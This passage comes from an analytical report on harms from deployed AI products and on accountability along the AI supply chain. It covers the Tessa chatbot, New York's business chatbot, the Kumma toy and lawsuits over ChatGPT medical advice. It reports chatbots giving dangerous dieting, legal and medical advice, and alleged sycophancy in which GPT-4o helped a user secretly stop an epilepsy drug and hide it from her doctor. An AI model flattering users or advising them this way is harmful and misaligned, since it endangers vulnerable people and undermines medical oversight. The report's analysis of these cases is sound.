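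*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* cites that reply as evidence that Tessa was never truly rule-based, and notes that the product included a "proprietary AI algorithm". The reply is weak evidence for this, because a program that picks from prewritten messages can easily pick the wrong one, and those messages typically include cheerful encouragement. An algorithm that chooses between fixed replies also carries a different risk from one that writes new ones, because its designers can read every reply before users do.

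Tessa lost that safeguard in 2022. Cass, a mental health chatbot company, ran Tessa on its systems free of charge. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass added an "enhanced question and answer feature" as part of a systems upgrade. The feature used generative AI, so Tessa could write answers that no psychologist had seen.

In March 2023 NEDA told the volunteers on its telephone helpline, which had run for more than 20 years, that it would close the service and expand its use of AI, including Tessa. (The charity later said that these were separate decisions and that it had not meant to suggest a chatbot could replace human contact.) Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, heard the news and tried the chatbot in May. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and it soon advised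 her to lose one or two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Such advice is common in weight-loss programmes, but focusing on weight loss can worsen an eating disorder. Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots, and the charity took Tessa down within 24 hours.

The two organisations disagree about whether NEDA knew of the change. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said the change was part of NEDA's contract. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said nobody had told the charity and that it "did not and would not have approved" the change. Both accounts could be true if the contract allowed upgrades in general and Cass did not mention this one.

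An earlier warning came in October 2022, when NEDA passed on screenshots from the head of another eating disorder charity, in which Tessa encouraged her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. According to Michigan Public, Rauws said this text was prewritten and did not involve generative AI, while Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it. If both are right, someone had added to the script after the psychologists finished with it, and the product already differed from the tested version in a second way. Rauws also described an incident in early 2023 in which NEDA reported an answer from the generative feature and Cass dealt with it. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant.

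The trial did not test a generative product, so its results do not show whether the new feature was safe. Tessa had a version gap because the part that produced its answers changed while its name and purpose stayed the same. There was also a population gap, since the trial aimed to prevent eating disorders in at-risk women, but NEDA later promoted the chatbot to people already struggling with them.

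Tessa is an unusually strong case report because there are screenshots, the supplier confirmed how the feature worked, and the designers explained what they had tested. The published accounts establish that Tessa gave dangerous advice to the people it was meant to protect. But Maxwell was trying the product out, and the accounts do not identify a user who became ill because of the advice.

Researchers have continued to work on scripted chatbots in this field. Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, ran a randomised trial of a different rule-based program, which gives a single session of support to people waiting for treatment. A hospital relying on that trial would need the supplier to promise not to change how the program answers without a new test.

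### New York's business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot for business owners on its MyCity website. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and drew on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. The launch announcement described these sources but gave no figure for how often the answers were right.

The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reported in March 2024 on its tests of New York City's chatbot. The chatbot said that landlords could reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers, that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in the city. A product can therefore give wrong answers even when it uses an official source of information. A lawyer could have found errors like these in an afternoon by asking the chatbot 50 common questions.

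The city kept the chatbot online. Eric Adams, then the mayor, argued that problems with new technology can be fixed only once it is in real use, and the city strengthened a warning that users should not treat the answers as legal advice. The warning hardly fits the chatbot's purpose, which was to tell business owners about the rules they must follow. From that point the case was a decision gap, although it was journalists who tested the chatbot, and they did so after the launch. In January 2026 the next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would shut the chatbot down. He described it as unusable and counted the savings towards closing the city's budget shortfall.

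The Markup's test does not show that a landlord turned anyone away because of the chatbot. If one did, the tenant would have been harmed without using the chatbot, and probably without knowing the source of the landlord's mistake. Tenants with vouchers are an affected community in this sense, and records of the chatbot's users would not include them.

### The teddy bear

Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the toy company FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. In November 2025 the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, described its tests of the bear in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. Kumma told the testers where in a house to find knives, pills and matches, and explained how to light a match. When they brought up sexual topics, it discussed them in detail and introduced new ones. Its safeguards worked fairly well in short exchanges but weakened in longer ones of ten minutes to an hour.

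The only known testing before this was OpenAI's own, which covered GPT-4o as a general model, not the toy built on it (a component gap). Kumma was also made for young children, while OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT (a population gap).

Within days, OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access for breaking its rules, and FoloToy withdrew its products from sale and announced a safety audit. The bear was back on sale about a week later. Futurism, a technology news site, then reported that the bear could use OpenAI's models again, this time from the newer GPT-5.1 family.

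The suspension shows that a developer can act against a product faster than most regulators could. But it came only after a consumer group had bought the bear and talked to it at length, so OpenAI's rules had not kept the toy off the market. A week is also a short time for an audit. Even 300 hour-long conversations without a failure would have been consistent with a failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, a child who had one such conversation with the bear every day would encounter an average of one failure in just over three months.

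The testers were adults who deliberately raised difficult subjects. Their report shows that the bear could talk to a child in this way, but it is unknown how many children heard similar things.

### The lawsuits over medical advice

In 2026 several people sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT. Their complaints include claims such as negligence and product liability. No court has yet decided on the allegations.

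Sam Nelson's parents sued OpenAI in May. According to Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a press release from their lawyers, he died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025 after following ChatGPT's advice. The suit alleges that ChatGPT coached him to take a dangerous combination of substances. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said the conversations took place on an earlier version that is no longer available. It added that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care and that the company had continued to strengthen the product's responses in sensitive situations.

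Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued on 22 July. ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026), a Reuters report, summarises his complaint. Winters had recurrent dizzy spells in 2025, and GPT-4o allegedly advised him to limit his movement and stay at home. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, it allegedly said this was probably not dangerous. He went into hospital the next day with blood clots in his lungs, and his doctors thought his lack of movement had probably caused them. Early in the conversations the chatbot told him to consult a professional, but according to the complaint it eventually stopped doing so. It also allegedly drew on his faith, with lines such as "Even this is under God's watch".

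KYMA's *Florida man sues OpenAI after ChatGPT's guidance lands him in the hospital* (2026) reports Winters's further claim that the chatbot convinced him seeking medical attention could even be lethal. OpenAI responded that treating chatbots "as the whole story" behind people's medical decisions oversimplifies a bigger challenge. Winters wants the court to order OpenAI to make ChatGPT end a conversation when someone needs immediate medical help, and to pause ChatGPT Health until outsiders have audited it. OpenAI announced the wider release of ChatGPT Health the day after he sued. Winters used GPT-4o in ordinary ChatGPT, so his experience is weak evidence about ChatGPT Health.

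In October, David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, filed another lawsuit. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, he alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He went into hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it. The timing alone is weak evidence that ChatGPT caused them, because people often start asking for medical advice when they are already becoming ill.

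The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI on 27 October. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) describes the complaint. Wan took 400 milligrams of lamotrigine a day for epilepsy. Amazon had told her that it was eliminating her job, and she worried that the drug would slow her speech in interviews. The complaint alleges that GPT-4o began a plan on 16 January 2026 to reduce her dose to zero in about 25 days, advised her before an appointment on 29 January not to tell her doctor, and praised her for declining a blood test that would have measured the drug. She died on or about 12 February.

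Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, adds that by 2025 Wan was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT, in Chinese, and regarded it as a friend. The New York Times examined her chat logs and found that she raised concerns about reducing the drug at least 158 times, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026). The chatbot sometimes told her to talk to her doctors but mostly did not. This count is much better evidence than a few quotations chosen by a lawyer. It still isn't a failure rate for other users, because all 158 exchanges involved one person, and a chatbot that has already agreed to a plan may be more likely to keep supporting it.

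OpenAI's spokesman called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and again said that the version was no longer available. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, about a day after Wan died. The withdrawal is relevant to the risk to current users, but it doesn't resolve the claim about Wan. It also makes it harder for outsiders to repeat her conversations and check how often the model gives the same advice.

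### What OpenAI had tested

Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT's Advice Led to Son's Overdose Death* reports that the Nelson family's lawyers argue OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o without proper safety testing. Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* includes a similar point from a lawyer for Winters about ChatGPT as a source of medical information.

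OpenAI had run domain-specific evaluations. Its system card for GPT-4o, a safety report from August 2024, gives results on a range of medical question sets, including 89.4% on the MedQA exam questions, compared with 78.2% for the previous model. OpenAI warned in the same document that these tests measured only clinical knowledge, not how useful the model would be in real work. A fairer criticism is therefore that OpenAI tested the wrong thing for this use, because nothing in a multiple-choice exam resembles a frightened person asking about the same drug for the hundredth time. On HealthBench, a harder test released later, GPT-4o scored 32% and OpenAI's o3 scored 60%. GPT-4o stayed available in ChatGPT for another nine months.

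An update to GPT-4o is a clearer example of a decision gap. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI said that the results of its standard tests and a trial with some users had looked good, but some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. The update may have affected some of the conversations in the Nelson and Winters cases, which took place in 2025. Wan's took place in January 2026, after the update had been withdrawn, so the withdrawal evidently did not remove every problem of this kind.

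Several of these cases involve long conversations. Winters alleges that the warnings faded, Wan's plan developed over weeks of constant messages, and Kumma's safeguards weakened within an hour. Two of the three are allegations, and journalists and lawyers may be drawn to dramatic chat histories. The cases still give testers a good reason to measure whether a model's advice gets worse as a conversation goes on, which a test of single questions cannot detect.

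### Whether the advice caused the injury

Wan's case shows how hard this is to establish even with full chat logs. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, the term used when an examination finds no other cause of death. Roughly one in 1,000 adults with epilepsy die this way each year, including some who take their medicine, and frequent seizures raise the risk. Wan began having seizures almost daily around 2021, according to Dupré, so her risk was probably high before she changed her dose.

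There is strong evidence that Wan had largely stopped taking the drug. According to EconoTimes, the complaint gives a level of 0.64 micrograms per millilitre after her death, against a usual laboratory range of 3 to 14. The official American label warns that stopping abruptly may increase seizures, and advises reducing the dose over at least two weeks. A 25-day plan is slower than that minimum, although the chatbot allegedly sped it up later, according to WPXI. The label also assumes that a doctor can stop the reduction if seizures return. Wan allegedly had seizures as the dose fell, and the chatbot allegedly described her symptoms as part of recovery. The hidden plan and the false reassurance may therefore have mattered more than the speed of the reduction.

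For the chatbot to have caused the death, stopping the drug must have caused it, and Wan must have stopped because of the chatbot. If stopping multiplied her risk of death by R, and q is the chance that she would have kept taking the drug without the chatbot's advice, then

chance that the advice made the difference = q × (R − 1) / R

With invented values of R = 3 and q = 0.7, the result is 0.7 × 2/3, or 47%. With R = 10 and q = 0.9, it is 81%. Studies of many patients can estimate R, but q concerns what one person would have done. Wan had previously wanted lower doses of another medicine, which lowers q somewhat. But she raised her worries 158 times, which suggests that a firm answer could have stopped her.

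The same two steps apply to Winters's complaint, which describes two errors. If the advice to stay still helped cause the clots, the chatbot contributed to the illness itself. The reassurance about his groin could have delayed treatment by a day at most, since he was in hospital the next day, but he says ChatGPT had been explaining away his symptoms for six weeks.

### Counting reports without counting uses

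The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit organisation, gathers reports of alleged harms and near misses involving AI, mostly from the news. It is useful for finding out what has gone wrong before. For example, a charity that plans a mental health chatbot can look up Tessa and learn to ask its supplier about upgrades. The database is much less useful for measuring risk, because a count of incidents gives bad advice to a tester the same weight as a death, and the entries often rest on claims that nobody has checked.

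The database also doesn't record how often AI is used. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. Between late 2023 and late 2024, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 100 million to 300 million. If overall AI use had also tripled, the number of incidents per user would have fallen by nearly half. Journalists' interest in AI failures changed over those years too, so the true trend could have been up or down.

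The number of reports about a product depends on

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures that someone notices and reports

In a hypothetical example, a popular English-language chatbot fails in 100 of a million conversations, and users report 10% of those failures. A council's chatbot for recent migrants fails in 100 of 10,000 conversations, and users report 1% of those failures. The council's chatbot fails a hundred times as often, but it has one report and the popular chatbot has ten.

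Lawsuits have the same problem to a greater degree. Four lawsuits don't show that harm is rare among the 40 million people a day who, by OpenAI's count, ask ChatGPT about health, because a lawsuit needs a serious injury, a saved chat history, a relative who thinks to look at it and a lawyer willing to take the case. Lawsuits also leave out the people whom the chatbot sent to a doctor in time. OpenAI could supply some of the missing data by publishing how many conversations concern stopping a prescribed medicine, and in what share of a random sample of them ChatGPT advised the person to speak to a doctor first.

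The least visible failures harm people who never saw the product, such as asylum claimants or tenants in New York. An incident database can include these failures only if somebody else finds the error.

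## What developers, deployers and communities know

A scribe that keeps mishearing one accent leaves evidence in several places. The patient knows what she said, the clinic has the note, the product maker may have logs of how people use the product, and the developer knows what speech the model learned from. Nobody has all of this. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a 2025 report for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describe a similar split. Developers may have no data from the products built on their models. Product makers do have such data, but privacy rules and competition may stop them from sharing it. Researchers and policymakers need data from everyone and may get it from no one. Together with the cases described so far, their account gives roughly this picture:

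| | Usually knows | Usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained and tested the model, and what changed between versions | Whom other companies' products affect, and how |
| Product maker | Its own instructions, filters and added data, and how people use the product | What the model learned from, and what happens after the output leaves the product |
| Deployer | Who uses the product, on whom, and who complained | The model's known weaknesses, and what other deployers have noticed |
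| Affected person | What was really said or done, and what it led to | Which product and model were involved, or that there was one |

### Why companies mostly test the model

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) draws on a review of the literature on evaluation and interviews with 16 people in late 2023 and early 2024. Four interviewees worked for developers, four for independent evaluation organisations, and most of the rest were academics. The researchers found that tests of models were far more common than tests of how people use them.

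Developers rely on benchmarks largely because they can run automatically and produce a number to compare with a rival's. One interviewee had built evaluations believing that people cared about them, and found that few did. Those few mostly wanted an overall score that made their own model look better than others. Red teaming had become popular partly because clients thought regulators cared about it.

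Testing a model in use also requires a particular use to test, and the developer of a general model cannot foresee every use. Tests with human participants take time and money, and some results were out of date by the time the evaluators finished. Deployers know the particular use, and one academic considered it due diligence for them to run their own tests when the stakes are high. But other interviewees doubted that deployers wanted to pay for testing. Developers and deployers therefore each have a reason to leave the testing to the other.

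Some interviewees described less innocent motives. One developer's employee spoke of wilful ignorance at companies that avoided evaluations so that nobody could hold them to account for the flaws. An employee of another developer said companies were often reluctant to document their decisions because they feared liability. An independent evaluator said suppliers had refused to help with a test because they did not want to be seen assisting with compliance. Each claim comes from one person, so they are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is, although the first two came from inside the industry.

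The report cites 12 of its 16 interviewees for the finding that affected communities rarely help design evaluations. Two model evaluators said their clients had never asked about involving communities. An employee of one developer said large companies were interested in the idea for publicity, but their development teams rarely knew about it. The institute's own list of interviewees includes nobody who spoke for an affected community.

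Tests of products in use have become less rare since then. Bean and colleagues have studied chatbots with members of the public, and OpenAI paid for the first study of AI Consult in Penda's clinics. Ontario tested finished AI scribe products before buying them, but did not measure how well they handled different accents.

### Somebody else's job

Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities about responsible AI guidelines, which ask engineers to consider how their systems might cause harm. The engineers often felt that such questions were outside their power, abilities or role.

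One reason engineers can overlook harm is modularity, the practice of building software from standard parts that a programmer can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but as a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains, it also splits up the knowledge an engineer would need in order to feel responsible. An engineer who improves how a speech model handles background noise may never learn that a stroke clinic uses it. An engineer at the company that supplies the clinic can't inspect the recordings used to train the model. Both can do careful work and still overlook what happens to a patient who pauses for a long time.

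Widder and Nafus's study explains how responsibility gets lost, but its 27 interviews can't show how often this leads to harm. The results were first published in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. Many product makers now rent a closed model, so even an engineer who wants to examine how it was built often cannot. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still relies on the study for the point that people take responsibility only for the parts they control, but this reflects the study's influence rather than new evidence.

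A deployer who accepts full responsibility may still be unaware of a risk. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons: a supplier may keep the risk confidential, may not know of it, or may have made a part that is harmless until it interacts with someone else's.

### What developers publish

Developers could close some of these gaps by publishing more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average was 41 points. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A middle group of seven, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, averaged 36.

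The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects the models have. The index's questions about use and effects cover, for example, which five outside products use the model most, how its use is spread across the world, and what kinds of feedback users send. A council will therefore rarely learn from the developer whether a model has caused trouble elsewhere. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a hospital can't tell how much of a model's high exam score comes from memorized questions.

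In 2024, developers scored an average of 58 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They scored 65% on its questions about distribution and use, more than on any other part of the index, according to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). The average fell in 2025, but the fall is hard to interpret because that edition had new questions and a different set of companies. The researchers also had to gather the information on six companies themselves. Some companies did become less open, however. Meta, for example, released no technical report for its Llama 4 model (Stanford University, 2025).

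The index measures what companies publish, which may be much less than they know. OpenAI, for example, could have detailed figures on its models' failures in each language and keep them private. A high score is also no evidence that a model is safe. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, which may insist on answers. If they do, hospitals and councils could benefit from asking for answers together.

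Product makers who use an open-weight model, one whose trained weights anyone can download, depend heavily on its model card. The card is published with the model and describes what it can do and where it falls short. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card, and 376 of the cards had some specific information on safety. Only 106 models had a policy on acceptable uses.

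The cards contained less information than these counts suggest. The team searched for terms from a US government list of AI risks and found at least one term about harmful bias in the documents of only 183 models, compared with 288 for information security. Many cards gave only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing the tests or the failures. A scribe company can't learn from such a warning how well the model handles accents or drug names. Cards also rarely recorded whether a developer had trained its model on another model's output, so a product maker can't tell which weaknesses the model may have inherited. Popular models were no better documented than obscure ones.

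Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that lists the models a model was derived from and the conditions under which it failed, and licences that make the rules on use binding. Counting keywords is a crude measure, since a card can contain the word "bias" without giving any useful information about it. The study also didn't examine whether product makers read the cards.

### How far a complaint can travel

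Information also has to travel upstream. Suppose that a scribe mishears a woman with a strong accent and writes that she has stopped taking her blood thinner. For the developer of the speech model to learn of the mistake and correct it, six things have to happen:

1. She has to see the note and recognise the error. Patients in England have often spotted mistakes in their notes, but people who claim asylum there never see the summary of their interview.
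2. She has to complain to the clinic, and the clinic has to ask whether the scribe was at fault. The doctor approved the note, so the clinic may well treat it as the doctor's slip, correct the record and close the matter. Many complaints probably stop here.
3. The clinic has to send the product maker some evidence. The recording may no longer exist, and privacy rules may prevent the clinic from sharing the transcript.
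4. The product maker has to find the cause, which could be the speech model, the language model or its own instructions. It might simply add the drug's name to a list of corrections. This would prevent the same mistake with that drug, but the scribe would go on mishearing the accent.
5. The product maker has to tell the developer, who will want examples that the product maker may not be free to pass on. If the product maker downloaded an open-weight model, the two companies may never have been in contact.
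6. The developer has to reproduce the fault, decide that it is worth fixing and warn the other companies that use the model.

In *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024), Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues tried to trace the consequences of possible flaws in PLIP, a model for medical images whose training data may have included illegal pictures. They found four later healthcare models that used PLIP, but the search took more than 60 hours because they had to read papers and model cards one by one. They propose records that software can search, so that everyone who depends on a faulty model gets an automatic warning.

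The woman could also write to the developer directly, if she knew which one it was. Pratt and Tanjaya found that developers generally offer an email address, a form or an online forum for feedback, but they rarely publish summaries of what they receive, and they disclose little about how they respond or put things right. Some may have good procedures that outsiders can't see. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment. Records along the chain are so poor that it is difficult to find where a failure began or who could repair it, and each company can plausibly blame another. None of these sources followed a real complaint from beginning to end, so it is unclear how many stop at each step.

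Even moderate losses at each step can keep nearly all errors from reaching the developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scribe makes 1,000 such errors. Patients notice 10% of them and complain to their clinics about a fifth of those, which makes 20 complaints. If clinics pass on a fifth of the complaints to the product maker, and it passes on a fifth of what it receives, the developer hears of only 0.8 errors. If the 20 complaints went to 20 different clinics, each clinic would see one mistake, and none would discover that the patients all had the same accent.

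Publicity can bypass this route. OpenAI cut off the maker of the talking teddy bear within days of a consumer group's report. But that group had the money to buy the toy, the time to test it and the attention of journalists, all of which most patients with an error in their medical notes lack.

Pratt and Tanjaya recommend that developers and product makers publish totals of incidents, violations and feedback, and share them with trusted outsiders. The Partnership on AI has since reviewed more than 150 documents to track the progress of 13 developers on such practices, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Totals would help most if they were broken down by group, since 20 complaints about one accent could easily go unnoticed among thousands about slow software.

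### Giving communities a say

Communities could also influence products before anyone has to complain. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) reviewed how developers and researchers had sought the public's views. Their methods included paying people to compare a model's answers, letting the public vote on rules for a model, red teaming, and projects with particular groups, such as disabled people or experts in maternal health. In most cases, participants gave opinions or advice and the developer decided what to do with that input. Anthropic, for example, asked about 1,000 American adults to vote on principles for a model, then kept only the principles with broad agreement.

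Suresh and colleagues point out that someone who contributes to a domain-specific evaluation has no guarantee that products built on the model won't harm others in their community. A midwife might spend weeks finding faults in a model's medical answers, but she would have no say in whether the developer fixes them or in what another company builds on the model a year later.

They call this limit the participatory ceiling and give two reasons for it. The first is that developers have little incentive to share control, particularly when they don't expect to be liable for what others do with the model, and working with campaigners exposes them to criticism. The second, which would apply even to a public-spirited developer, is that people know most about their own circumstances, but a general model isn't built for any particular setting. A teacher can judge the risks of a tutoring program in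 her own classroom far better than she can judge whether respectfulness or clarity matters more in a model meant for everyone.

Their proposal therefore moves most of the participation downstream. It has three layers, named after the parts of a floor, and they illustrate it with medical transcription:

- At the foundation, a developer provides a general speech model and responds to problems that others report.
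- The subfloor serves one field, in this case clinical care. Patients' organisations pool recordings and decide which dangers to test for. A group in a mostly Black community might collect African American English and ask Black midwives what to check in maternity care. An organisation of Asian-American immigrants might contribute other accents and raise mental health as a concern. Together they adapt a shared speech model and audit it regularly.
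- At the surface, a particular clinic, with its patients and staff, decides whether to use a scribe at all. If it does, it tests the scribe on local cases and lets patients opt out.

With the subfloor, each clinic doesn't have to collect speech in rare accents by itself. The subfloor could also deal with scattered complaints. In an example from banking, Suresh and colleagues suggest public hotlines and working groups to find patterns across many companies. A similar hotline for scribes could collect the 20 complaints from 20 clinics in one place.

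There is little evidence so far that such participation changes products. The paper's examples are hypothetical, although the team discussed each with an expert in the field. The paper also cites real projects in which participants helped shape a single application, including translation for languages with little written data and a news classifier for activists who monitor violence against women. None of these required a large company to alter its foundation model. UbuntuAI, which aims to let African artists license a shared collection of their work and be paid for it, comes closer to giving participants control, but it was still exploratory.

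The technical part of the proposal is more plausible. Retraining Whisper on medical audio worked for Nabla, so recordings from the right speakers may well help. But Nabla chose its audio itself, so its result is not evidence that a community's decisions would have any influence. A useful trial would test the same scribe on speakers of each dialect, with and without retraining on the pooled recordings. It would also track how often a clinic or supplier changed its plans because of what the patients' organisations had found.

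Nabla used 740 hours of English audio. Collecting that much would take 740 volunteers recording an hour each, plus people to transcribe and check the recordings. One dialect might need much less, but the work would fall on people whom products already serve badly, while a company sold the result. One of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees warned that participation is not sustainable without funding, and asked whether the public or the auditors should pay. The interviewee also worried that evaluators would treat participants only as data points. Suresh and colleagues are also concerned about unpaid labour, and want communities to be free to withhold their data or reject a product.

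They also worry that adding layers could obscure who is accountable. They compare a developer to a company that runs an app store, which can set conditions for apps and remove those that break them. The comparison leaves open what the developer owes to someone an app injures, and what a patients' organisation owes if it passes on a flaw it inherited. A subfloor that covered a whole language might become as remote as the developer, and a company could use a community's involvement mainly to make its product look good.

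In the transcription example, a clinic accused of keeping false notes could blame the patients' organisations that had audited the speech model, and those organisations could blame the developer. Their audit would also be a domain-specific evaluation, so the developer's next update could make it out of date.

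## Who is responsible

When several organisations contribute to a harm, each can truthfully say that the others contributed too. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He observed that so many officials contribute to a modern government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computers and added three more barriers to accountability: programmers dismiss bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer as if it had made a choice, and companies own software but deny responsibility for it in their licences. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) restates these three barriers.

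People can be responsible for a harm even when many others contributed to it. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If it excused one person, it would excuse everyone else involved, and nobody would be responsible for something that people had plainly done. Ignorance is an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for a mistake they did not foresee if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, also argue that other philosophers have concluded too quickly that responsibility disappears when people act together.

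Thompson accepts that the blame individuals bear may still add up to less than the harm. He therefore proposes appointing independent, well-informed people in advance to watch for faults in how an organisation works and get them corrected. If they neglect this, they are clearly to blame. A hospital could appoint such a person for its AI products, but nobody has the authority to appoint one for a whole chain of separate companies.

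*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) examines that chain of companies. The people in Nissenbaum's "many hands" problem mostly worked for one organisation, or for a vendor that assembled a finished program. An AI product now often relies on services that other companies keep running and can change at any time. The companies also depend on each other unequally. A scribe company may be unable to operate without the model it builds on, while the model's developer has thousands of other customers.

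Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what a company can see of its supply chain its "accountability horizon". Some companies know about the model and others know how it is used, so often none of them can assess the risk properly. Even so, a company that supplies interchangeable storage is less responsible than one whose model determines the output. Cobbe and colleagues offer no formula for dividing responsibility, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* notes that researchers have documented few of the relationships between companies.

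### The developer, the product maker or both

The argument for holding the developer responsible is that it controls the model. If 2,000 companies build on a speech model that makes errors with one accent, the developer could do more by testing and fixing the model once than the companies could through 2,000 separate efforts, because they have less money and less access to the model. Liability would give the developer a reason to do so. Developers are also fewer and usually richer than their customers, so regulators can supervise them more easily and injured people are more likely to receive compensation.

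However, a developer cannot judge every use in advance. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, give the example of a model that is trained never to produce racist language and so might be useless for finding old property deeds that bar buyers of certain races. They also think researchers understand too little about how bias passes from a model to a product to justify strict fairness rules for the model alone. The mixed results of the experiments fit this view. A developer that had to pay for every misuse might also ban risky uses, including a clinic's attempt to adapt a model to its patients' accents.

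Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, favour regulating the foundation model's developer first. Their main concerns are severe dangers, such as help with weapons, and companies that modify a model. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for accessing and modifying OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year, far too many for a regulator to supervise closely. Their proposal would require developers to consider how others might modify their models and to add safeguards where feasible. If that proved insufficient, product makers who knowingly weaken safeguards, or have reason to think they have created an unacceptable risk, would have to register and show that the risk is under control. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, possibly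 because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.

The argument for holding the product maker and the deployer responsible is that they know how the product will be used. A company that makes an AI scribe knows that its customers are clinics, designs the screen on which doctors review the notes, and can require them to confirm each drug. A clinic knows how many of its patients have had a stroke and can decide not to use the product. But a rule aimed only at these organisations can demand things they cannot do. Cobbe and colleagues objected that the draft EU AI Act could make a customer responsible for a model's training even though only the developer had access to it. Such a customer may be tempted to claim compliance anyway, while the developer has no duty to fix anything. Deployers can also pass responsibility to their staff, as councils do when they make social workers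 answer for a transcription tool's mistakes.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would divide responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. Raman and colleagues apply a similar idea by giving separate duties to those who supply a general model and those who build it into an application. Developers and other suppliers would disclose which companies use the model and in what fields, and fund research into which biases survive adaptation. Application builders would disclose the application's uses and how it personalises answers. They would also collect data on which groups use it, while protecting people whom the data could endanger, and have their own staff and outsiders test it before and after release on real and artificial data.

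These duties require a company to find things out, so it could meet all of them and still sell a product that fails one community. Raman and colleagues reply that nobody can set a sensible numerical standard for fairness without knowing how a model will be used. That is a good reason not to set a standard for a general model, but a poor reason not to set one for a scribe, because its use is known.

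Another weakness of dividing responsibility by knowledge is that a company could reduce its share by not looking for problems. Thompson's standard avoids this by counting what the company should have known. Dividing responsibility on any basis can also leave the injured person without full compensation. Suppose a court values an injury at €500,000 and assigns 50% to the scribe company, 30% to the developer and 20% to the clinic. If each pays only its own share and the scribe company is bankrupt, the patient receives €250,000. If each is liable for the whole amount, the patient can collect all of it from the developer and the clinic, which then bear the loss. According to a review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper on the legal site Jotwell, the problem of many hands has already led to arguments for strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, and for enterprise liability, which treats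 connected businesses as one.

It is probably fairest to let the injured person claim the full amount from any liable company, and let the companies divide the cost afterwards according to how much control each had and what each knew or should have known. The companies are much better placed than the injured person to establish who caused a fault.

### Passing the risk down by contract

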